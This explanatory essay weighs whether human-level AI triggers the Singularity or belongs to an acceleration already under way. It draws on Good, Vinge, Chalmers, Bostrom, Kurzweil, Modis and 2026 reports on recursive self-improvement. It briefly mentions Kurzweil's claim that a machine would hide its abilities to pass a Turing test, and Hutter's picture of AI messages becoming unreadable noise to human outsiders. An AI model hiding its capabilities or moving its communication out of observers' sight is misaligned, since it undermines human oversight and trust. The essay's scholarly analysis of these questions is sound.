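# Does human-level AI start the Singularity, or is it a product of a transition already under way?

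## The two views and how they could be told apart

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical change in technology so fast or so deep that human affairs could not continue as before. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to play a central part, but they disagree about what part. Some hold that the Singularity begins when machines match human intelligence, because machines can then take over building better machines. Others hold that the change began much earlier, in computing, in the economy or in the whole history of technology, and that human-level AI is one of its products. If the first view is right, the Singularity cannot begin before human-level AI arrives, whereas if the second is right, it may already be decades or centuries old.

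### What "Singularity" has meant

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that this gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's own summary of the conversation, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. The passage anticipates the later dispute by describing the acceleration as already under way and the singularity as still ahead.

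In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, thinks the technological sense comes from the black hole, whose horizon hides everything behind it from an outside observer. That origin fits later writers who stress that nobody can predict what follows better than it fits two mathematicians talking in the 1950s.

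Eden's more useful finding is that careful accounts of the Singularity share three elements. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which may be machine intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through matter, depending on the writer. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, which some writers expect to last hours and others decades. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, whether in machines or enhanced people. A writer can accept two of these and reject the third. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier gains in complexity.

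Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, divided the discussion into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. A page on LessWrong, an online forum, associates them with Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and I. J. Good respectively. The central claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself. This claim does not require any particular machine to arrive at any particular time.

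Economists have tried to define the Singularity in measurable terms. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions going back to 1965, including William Nordhaus's, which puts the Singularity at the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. An economy growing 25 percent a year would meet this definition even if no one had built a brilliant machine, and building one would not be enough if growth stayed the same. People therefore disagree about when the Singularity starts partly because some use the word for a period of fast change and others for the creation of a mind greater than ours.

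### Why "human-level" is hard to date

Human-level AI, in the strict sense, does the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. This definition leaves open which people (the average adult or the best specialist) and which work. The answers can move the date at which AI reaches human level by years, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give an example in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about fifty-twofold in April 2026, so Claude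 passed the researcher's fourfold speedup at some time in those eleven months. Favaro and Clark also report that many Anthropic staff judged Claude's code to be about as good as human code by mid-2026, and that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to judge which goals were worth pursuing. Anthropic's assessment of its own product therefore puts human-level AI in the past for speeding up code, roughly in the present for code quality, and in the future for choosing goals.

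These are the company's own figures, but sceptics describe the same pattern. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who doubts that a sudden takeoff is near, writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that current models are "jagged". He argues that they are clever in different ways from people, so they will not look like simple replacements for remote workers, even where using them works better than working with a person.

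Cunningham quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, who defines three milestones for AI in any sector of work. AI reaches adequacy when the sector could still produce something, however painfully, without any humans. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise productivity. All three are plausible meanings of "machines have caught up", and each sector reaches them on its own dates.

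Under the strict definition, which requires a system to match people at everything, AI reaches human level only when its weakest ability does. By then, its strongest abilities may have been superhuman for years. If those include writing software and running experiments, AI could speed up its own development before it reaches human level. Anyone who says that human-level AI starts the Singularity therefore has to specify which abilities must be at human level.

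### Three views of the cause

On the trigger view, reaching human-level AI sets off the Singularity. Good and Vinge gave the classic statements of this view. Progress before that point may be quick, but human researchers produce it, and the transition does not begin until a machine can replace them.

On the process view, the transition is already under way and human-level AI is one of its effects. Kurzweil, who charts technological progress over long periods, is its best-known defender.

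Some people who model AI research mathematically hold a third position, the feedback-threshold view. They think the Singularity has a starting point, but that its timing depends on how strongly AI speeds its own improvement, and that matching humans has no special importance. Mikhail Burtsev states this view most plainly in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He treats the researchers, laboratories, computers and models as one system and asks what happens to a small gain in AI's ability to do research. The gain fades over successive generations of models unless the system is past a critical boundary, where it leads to further gains that outpace the growing difficulty of research. This boundary need not lie at any particular level of capability.

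"Cause" covers several relations in this dispute, which a fire can illustrate. The match is the trigger, which determines when the fire starts. Oxygen is an enabling condition. The fire needs it, but it was in the room for years, so it doesn't explain the timing. Smoke is a by-product, which the fire produces but doesn't need. Heat is an effect that also becomes a cause, since burning wood heats the wood beside it until that burns too.

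On the trigger view, human-level AI starts the Singularity, while fast chips, electricity and large stores of data are conditions that make it possible. The process view has two versions that are easy to confuse. Human-level AI might be only a sign of a general acceleration that would go on just as fast without it, or it might be a product of earlier technology that then drives later technology. The second version agrees with the trigger view that machines that match people would change the pace, but denies that the acceleration starts with them. On the feedback-threshold view, the acceleration sustains itself only if each advance contributes enough to the next to outweigh whatever slows progress, and otherwise it dies out.

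These positions imply different outcomes if AI never matches people at choosing research goals, and so never strictly reaches human level, but keeps improving at everything else. On the trigger view, there would be no Singularity. If human-level AI is only a by-product, the wider acceleration would continue unchanged. If it is an effect that feeds back, the acceleration would continue with less driving it. On the feedback-threshold view, the Singularity might still begin if AI's other abilities supplied enough feedback. Burtsev's model allows for this, since people can stay inside the loop as long as laboratories check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently.

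### When it starts and when anyone could notice

Two people may agree that feedback between AI and AI research drives the transition but disagree about when it starts, with one choosing 2020 and the other 2040. The transition may also become visible only some time after it starts. An epidemic, for example, sustains itself once each case leads to more than one new case, and this can happen weeks before hospitals notice anything unusual.

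Burtsev calls his measure of feedback a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, and finds the same lag. Just past the critical boundary, the rate of amplification is barely above zero, and it climbs smoothly from there. Each gain also has to wait for the next generation of models before it can contribute to further gains. AI research could thus amplify itself for some time while its progress looked ordinary. Progress can also be very fast without any self-amplification, because of more money, chips and researchers. A steep rise in test scores is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a Singularity in this sense. Lambert warns of a similar misreading in Interconnects: "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens, and people on the steep part cannot easily tell that it will flatten.

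### Three senses of recursive self-improvement

Most arguments about the onset rely on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that people were using the phrase in three ways in 2026. Some mean any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, and Whitfill and Cunningham put Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in this group. Lambert means feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean full autonomy, where a system designs and develops its own successor.

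Choosing among these definitions nearly amounts to choosing a date for when recursive self-improvement begins. If any feedback loop counts, it began long ago. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that AI has had feedback loops for a long time, and that a definition this loose would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Someone who uses the phrase this way already accepts most of the process view.

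If the feedback must produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power, then the date has to be determined by measurement. Cunningham and colleagues attempted a rough measurement in September 2026 and concluded that the feedback was still too weak, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

Defining recursive self-improvement as full autonomy puts its onset in the future. "We are not there yet", Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026. It also puts the onset close to human-level AI almost by definition, since a system that can do all of AI research unaided must match people at one of their harder jobs. This makes the trigger view look stronger than it is. In remarks that Cunningham quotes, Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" meaning from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity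 of the laboratories. People who use different definitions could agree on every fact about AI laboratories in 2026 and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the technical literature also uses the same terms, "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve", for fundamentally different ambitions.

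There may also be more than one feedback loop, each starting at a different time. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Automation will probably reach software first, where delays are shortest, and chip production last, because new factories take so long to build. If the software loop proved too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, better chips could make up the shortfall some years later.

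### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In this dispute, exponential growth means growth by the same percentage in every period, not just any fast growth. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger, fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

If a quantity y starts at 1 and dy/dt = 0.01y, it grows at a steady 1 percent a year and doubles every 69 years. If instead dy/dt = 0.01y², the growth rate is 0.01y, so it rises from 1 percent a year at the start to 2 percent when y has doubled and 4 percent when y has doubled again. The solution is y = 1/(1 − 0.01t). The first doubling takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 100 years.

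| Size of y | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 50 |
| 4 | 139 | 75 |
| 8 | 208 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 277 | 93.75 |
| 1,024 | 693 | 99.9 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the year-100 date shows only that the formula must fail before then. Even a small departure from exponential growth can produce such a date. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the formula still reaches infinity, but in year 1,000. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) similarly reported that even small increasing returns usually led to radical growth in the models it reviewed.

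The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, distinguish two kinds of accelerating growth. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every moment, and in the other, output becomes infinite in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Most other writers use the term loosely for any runaway rise in machine intelligence that machines themselves drive.

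Any stretch of an exponential curve looks like any other after a change of scale, so a smooth exponential record in computing cannot by itself give a date for the Singularity. A date requires a further assumption, such as that the Singularity starts when computers match the brain. A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, when it goes to infinity, but it follows the same equation throughout, and nothing new happens just before that date to cause the rapid growth. A long hyperbolic record would therefore fit the process view. The trigger view requires the equation to change at human-level AI, from a steady growth rate to a rising one.

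The curves are hard to tell apart early. After ten years, the hyperbolic quantity in the example is 1.111 and the exponential one is 1.105, a gap of about half a percent. Most economic and technical records have larger errors than that.

### What each view predicts

On the trigger view, the years before human-level AI should look like ordinary technological progress, perhaps fast but in line with the growth of research staff, money and computing power. AI tools may help, but they should not change the trend much while people still do the essential parts of the work. The break from the trend should come when AI reaches human level or soon after, and superintelligence should follow shortly. Strong self-sustaining acceleration well before machines matched people would count against this view. Several uneventful years after human-level AI would also count against it, unless a shortage of computing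 power or a legal restriction had held the machines back.

On the process view, records from long before modern AI should show acceleration, and the same pattern should continue through the arrival of human-level AI and the years after it. This may still mean enormous change if the pattern was already steepening. Long-run records that were flat, or that showed decades of slowing before AI took off, would count strongly against the view. A sharp break when AI reaches human level would count against the version in which AI is a by-product. The version in which AI feeds back into progress is harder to refute because it is compatible with a moderate speedup.

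On the feedback-threshold view, the change of pace can come before or after AI reaches human level. AI that is excellent at research but poor at much else could start it early. Machines could also match people at all kinds of work without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. An acceleration might also start and then die out, because Burtsev's boundary can be crossed in both directions. If the feedback became strong enough just as machines matched human researchers, the trigger view and the feedback-threshold view would predict the same curve. To tell the two views apart, someone would have to measure inside the laboratories how much each gain in AI's ability speeds up the next one, and how much harder the next one has become.

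## The argument that human-level AI starts the Singularity

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the trigger argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

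By definition, an ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The argument also requires that it can design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies this step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, provided that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer.

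Good's argument does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the improvements shrank quickly enough, the series could continue forever without producing a machine much more intelligent than the first. His definition is also stronger than the argument requires, because a machine only has to surpass people at designing machines to start the series.

People have to design the first such machine. Good believed they would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories. He expected people to succeed before 2000.

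### Vinge's "precise cause"

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) presented the mechanism Good described as a turning point in history. He told a NASA symposium that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life, and that its "precise cause" was the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Such an entity might be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person with a very close link to a machine, or a person with a biologically improved brain.

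Vinge argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities at ever shorter intervals. He expected signs beforehand, such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs, but he treated them only as symptoms of the Singularity's approach.

Vinge knew that he was changing the meaning of "Singularity". He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, whereas for Vinge the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence. Without it, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If machines never became intelligent, he wrote, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. This future would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

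This scenario is far from the process view, because Vinge thought that even the long-running progress in hardware would stall unless machines took over the designing. But hardware kept improving well past his date without any superhuman designer. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

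In a talk titled *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) moved a little towards the process view. He kept his forecast that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. But he now described several lines of research advancing together, with hundreds of thousands of researchers, many of whom did not know they were taking part. He said that watching them felt like seeing "not a trend, but an avalanche". He also thought that the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years, might be a better precedent than the rise of humans. A single advance could still set off the Singularity, but with so many people working on different lines of research, it may be impossible to tell which one did.

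### From surpassing people to matching them

Good wrote about machines that far surpass people, and Vinge about machines that surpass them, but many later writers put the threshold where machines match people. One reason is that they expect the gap between matching and surpassing people to be short, and a gap of, say, two years matters little when the date of human-level AI is uncertain by more than twenty. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine equivalent to a human, they could almost certainly build a more intelligent one soon after. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes a similar claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected machines and humans to be roughly matched only briefly.

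A machine that only matches a human researcher can do that researcher's job. Because it is a program, it may also work faster or run as thousands of copies. A group of such machines could outperform any human team even if no single machine was smarter than a person. A machine that was at least as good as people at everything would also already be far better than them at many things.

Good's argument begins with a machine that is already a better designer than any person. If the argument begins instead with a machine of human ability, it also needs a reason to think that machines will not stay at that level for long.

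### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers takes on that extra burden openly. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
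2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, whereas Vinge thought the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or even a day or two. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

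He gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible, because a more accurate simulation is still only as clever as the brain. Chalmers thinks that AI will either come from an extendible method or soon help people find one. An opponent could claim that humans happen to be at a limit, either of intelligence itself or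 of what humans can build. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

People may still be doing the work in this second step, since Chalmers writes that "we" will have the capacity to extend the method. Human-level AI would then be an earlier product of the method that yields AI+, not the cause of AI+. Machines don't have to take over until the third premise. On a close reading, Chalmers's argument has much the same trigger as Good's, a machine that surpasses people, and the arrival of human-level AI is mainly a sign that this machine is near.

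The third premise restates Good's argument as a chain. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If it can create a machine that is more intelligent than itself by at least that amount, and each successor can do the same, then enough steps lead to superintelligence. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

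The argument depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation of machines to the next. If every machine can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 50th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) rejects the argument because he finds the growth it assumes scientifically implausible.

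The numbers also depend on how one measures intelligence, and some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need to assume it is. The argument only needs one self-amplifying ability, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with even more. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they correlate with it, which is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version fits the uneven AI systems of the 2020s better than the original does, since a system that is excellent at programming and poor at much else might be enough.

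Chalmers weakens the trigger view by conceding that a system whose overall intelligence was far below the human level could start the same chain, if it could improve itself or design significantly better successors. He doubts that such systems exist, because humans are the clearest example of anything able to amplify intelligence in this way. But in principle his argument requires an ability to make better designers, which might also appear in systems other than human-level AI. The feedback-threshold view starts from that ability too.

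### Speed, copies and spare hardware

Three further reasons support the claim that machines would not stay near the human level for long.

The first argument concerns speed. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by computer designers. When human-equivalent programs take over the designing, their first two years of work take two calendar years and double their own speed. The next two years of work then take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed has become infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes the odd result that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would then imply its own breakdown, because the doublings would come faster and faster.

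No physical process can reach infinite speed, and the sum ignores the time taken by everything except thinking. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. Speed is also different from intelligence. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running very fast, which might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight. Walsh uses this example to object to the Singularity, but the objection is weaker against the trigger view, because a human-level machine would start with the abilities of a researcher, and a good researcher might achieve a great deal in a thousand years.

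A second reason is that an AI system's program and memory can be copied exactly, so an organisation that has one artificial researcher can have as many as it can afford to run. Genewein and colleagues compare this with the history of Moore's law, which now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the 1970s. Training human researchers takes years, but a laboratory could increase its number of artificial ones about twentyfold within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Even a machine no better than people at AI research could therefore speed it up. It is less certain how much copies can achieve together, since human groups benefit from their members' different skills and a thousand copies of one system might all miss the same idea.

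The third reason is that the hardware may already exist when the software is ready. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software for a human-equivalent machine, so computers would be substantially more powerful than the brain by the time it worked. The first such machine could then run very fast, or in many copies, from the beginning. Chalmers also thought in 2010 that software was the main obstacle.

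Progress would be slower if the first human-level system needed most of the best hardware available. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At that rate, a system that initially cost a thousand times as much to run as a human researcher would cost about the same as the researcher after five years. Five years is short in the history of technology, but long enough to separate the arrival of human-level AI from any explosion that follows.

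### Why the human level should matter

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, thinks that machines will surpass people, and in 2016 he expected this to happen in thirty or forty years. He denies that a runaway would follow. One of his objections is that there is no good reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point, as the trigger view does. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to humans, and humans vary, so he asks whether the machine has to exceed the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans are close relatives of the apes, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is not special either. He allows that there might be a tipping point at some other level.

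Defenders of the trigger view can reply that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that could start a runaway, and even a superhuman machine they designed might not be able to.

His answer counts against the claim that human ability guarantees a runaway, but not against a more modest reply, which does not require human intelligence to have a special place in nature. Progress in AI has depended on the abilities of the people who design it, so they are the relevant standard of comparison, much as existing staff are when an employer assesses an applicant. A machine that can do the designers' work adds to the effort behind further progress in a way that a machine with the abilities of a mouse does not.

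The modest reply also makes AI researchers the right humans to compare machines with, rather than the average adult or the greatest genius. But it supports a claim only about when machines could take over AI research, not about whether the research would then keep speeding up.

Walsh also objects that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to learn. In 2016 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind then-recent advances in speech and image recognition, had not improved itself, and that every improvement had come from human effort. The distinction is still a good one, but the description is out of date. Claude's large speedups of AI training code, for example, improve the process that produces AI models. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better programs and has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that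 makes up much of the computation in AI.

### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom offered a more exact way to say when machines take over. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. It is high when a lot of good work produces only a small gain. The crossover is the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people and other outsiders.

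Under this definition, the crossover can come before or after AI reaches human level. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers might run 20,000 copies of an AI system, each doing a tenth as much useful research as a person. Together the copies would do the work of 2,000 people, twice as much as the human staff, so the crossover would already have happened. If the laboratory instead had a system as good as its researchers at every part of the job, but could run only 100 copies, the copies would do about a tenth as much work as the human staff, and the crossover would not yet have happened.

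The first case assumes that laboratories can divide research into pieces that weak systems can handle. If an essential step required a person, that step would limit the pace of the whole project, and the crossover would move closer to the human level or beyond it. The date of the crossover therefore depends on how capable the system is, how much it costs to run, and how well research divides into parts.

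The crossover also does not guarantee an acceleration. If optimisation power doubled while recalcitrance tripled, progress would slow to two-thirds of its earlier rate, even with machines doing nearly all the work. The trigger view therefore requires that the crossover come at about the human level and that recalcitrance not rise too quickly afterwards, and Good's argument establishes neither.

### Whether anyone could see an explosion

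Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, asks how an intelligence explosion would look to different observers. He distinguishes insiders, the programs taking part in it, from outsiders, the ordinary humans watching.

Suppose every process in the insiders' world speeds up by the same factor. Their thoughts run faster, but so do their clocks and conversations, so they notice no change in themselves. They might notice only that the physical world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders see a speedup at first, and perhaps some growth in intelligence. Later, the insiders' affairs move too fast for outsiders to follow, and their messages may look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter wonders whether an explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

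Hutter's puzzle applies mainly to the later stages of an explosion, and more to an explosion of speed than to one of intelligence. In his account, outsiders would see the explosion begin and would see its physical effects, such as factories turning more and more matter into computers. If a Singularity is a change after which human affairs cannot continue as before, outsiders could recognize one from the disruption to their own affairs. The puzzle does show that faster computing is not by itself greater intelligence, so anyone who relies on the speed argument needs a further reason to expect cleverer machines.

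Hutter also writes that a singularity may already be unavoidable, although people usually regard the first superintelligences as the point of no return, because governments find it very hard to resist technological and market forces. He compares this to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engines to do so. Human-level AI could still start a Singularity that had become unavoidable years earlier, so this possibility is consistent with the trigger view.

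### What might follow human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues start where Good's argument does, and ask how AI could keep developing after it reaches the human level. They set a low bar for that level, roughly the median person's ability on most cognitive tasks, and a very high one for superintelligence. A superintelligent system would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

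AI could advance beyond human level by four routes, any of which could operate alongside the others. Developers could keep adding computing power and data, or they could discover new kinds of algorithms. Large groups of AI systems could achieve together what no single system can. AI could also speed up its own development through recursive improvement.

The best support for the view that human-level AI would trigger the Singularity comes from the possibility of large groups of AI systems. Even if individual systems never got past the human level, continued growth in computing power could let people run millions of them within a few years. The systems could divide up problems and share what they learned far more quickly than people can, so the group might be superintelligent even if no single system was. Genewein and colleagues do not know how many kinds of problem this approach would work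 on.

Genewein and colleagues describe three forms that recursive improvement could take and compare them to the evolution of human abilities. AI can improve the code and designs of later systems, much as genetic evolution changed the brain. It can also produce proofs, tools and other results that later systems learn from, as people learn from the culture of earlier generations. Finally, groups of AI systems can specialise, save resources and use the savings for further growth. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms, with people still involved, are arguably already happening. They do not claim to know whether stronger forms would lead to explosive growth or stall, because there is no precedent.

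The first route, through more computing power and data, fits the trigger view least well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts more efficient algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, and round down. These trends began well before human-level AI, and on this route they would carry AI past the human level without any new cause. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if progress keeps accelerating, human-level AI may bring one in a series of step changes rather than a single great one.

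## The argument that the transition is already under way

Defenders of the process view expect roughly a series of step changes, with human-level AI as one of several. Forecasts of this kind are older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended his law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

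His successors date the start of the process anywhere from the origin of life to the 2020s, and one of them thinks it had ended by 1918.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He thinks both speed up because each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

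Any single method eventually stops improving. Kurzweil argues that another then replaces it, and he counts five such methods in computing: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the trend began decades before the integrated circuit, he concluded that Moore's law was one instance of a more general trend.

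On this account, AI arrives because computing becomes cheap enough and people learn enough about how the brain works. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats his 1999 forecast that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. A machine passes if judges who exchange text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had also predicted a computer that can do basically anything a human can for the same year. He thinks the machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the test, because by then it would be far better than the best humans in most fields.

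Kurzweil puts the Singularity around 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI, so in his scheme the two cannot be the same event. He defines the Singularity as the point at which people have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached the later date in his 2005 book. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. If the world spent $10¹² a year on computing, each year's new hardware would perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, which is his estimate for all living human brains together. He did not think this would change human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of the human race, which he thought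 would be enough.

AI Impacts objects that the calculation gives no reason to think a billion is the right number, or that the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. A machine workforce as large as humanity, renewed every year, sounds like enough to prevent human affairs from continuing as before.

The calculation also requires computing to improve much faster than it has. A billionfold gain takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires one every five or six months. This may have seemed reasonable to Kurzweil in 2001, because the doubling time had fallen to a year and he expected it to keep falling. But in 2024 he gave it as about sixteen months, and he described his updated graph of computing power per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. At that rate, thirty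 doublings take forty years and end in the 2070s. More spending or better software could make up some of the difference. Still, the part of his law that most clearly predicts an acceleration is the second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, and his later figures do not show that rise.

### Modis's objections

The case for an acceleration before computing rests largely on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first humans and the internet, with ever shorter gaps between them. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled most of these lists and became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the data for the milestone graphs in Kurzweil's 2005 book came from two of his own articles, which used fourteen sets of milestones. Modis had supplied the dates for one set himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other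 twelve sets had strongly influenced both those dates and those guesses. Only Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth set, which was an average of thirteen of the others, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who draw up such lists know more about recent events than about remote ones. The entries will therefore tend to cluster near the present even if the true pace of change is constant, and a list made in 1800 might well have clustered near 1800.

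Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that the exponential is also the wrong curve. He thinks natural growth follows a logistic, or S-curve, because it depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential. When it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent higher, enough to distinguish the two in good data. Modis judged from American oil production, Moore's law and world population that growth begins to look explosive between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. If so, a trend that already looks explosive can grow to at most about 14 times its current level.

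Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a steeper one to take over whenever one flattens. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves has an overall S-curve of its own, which must flatten too. He may be right, but his argument doesn't establish when that will happen. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

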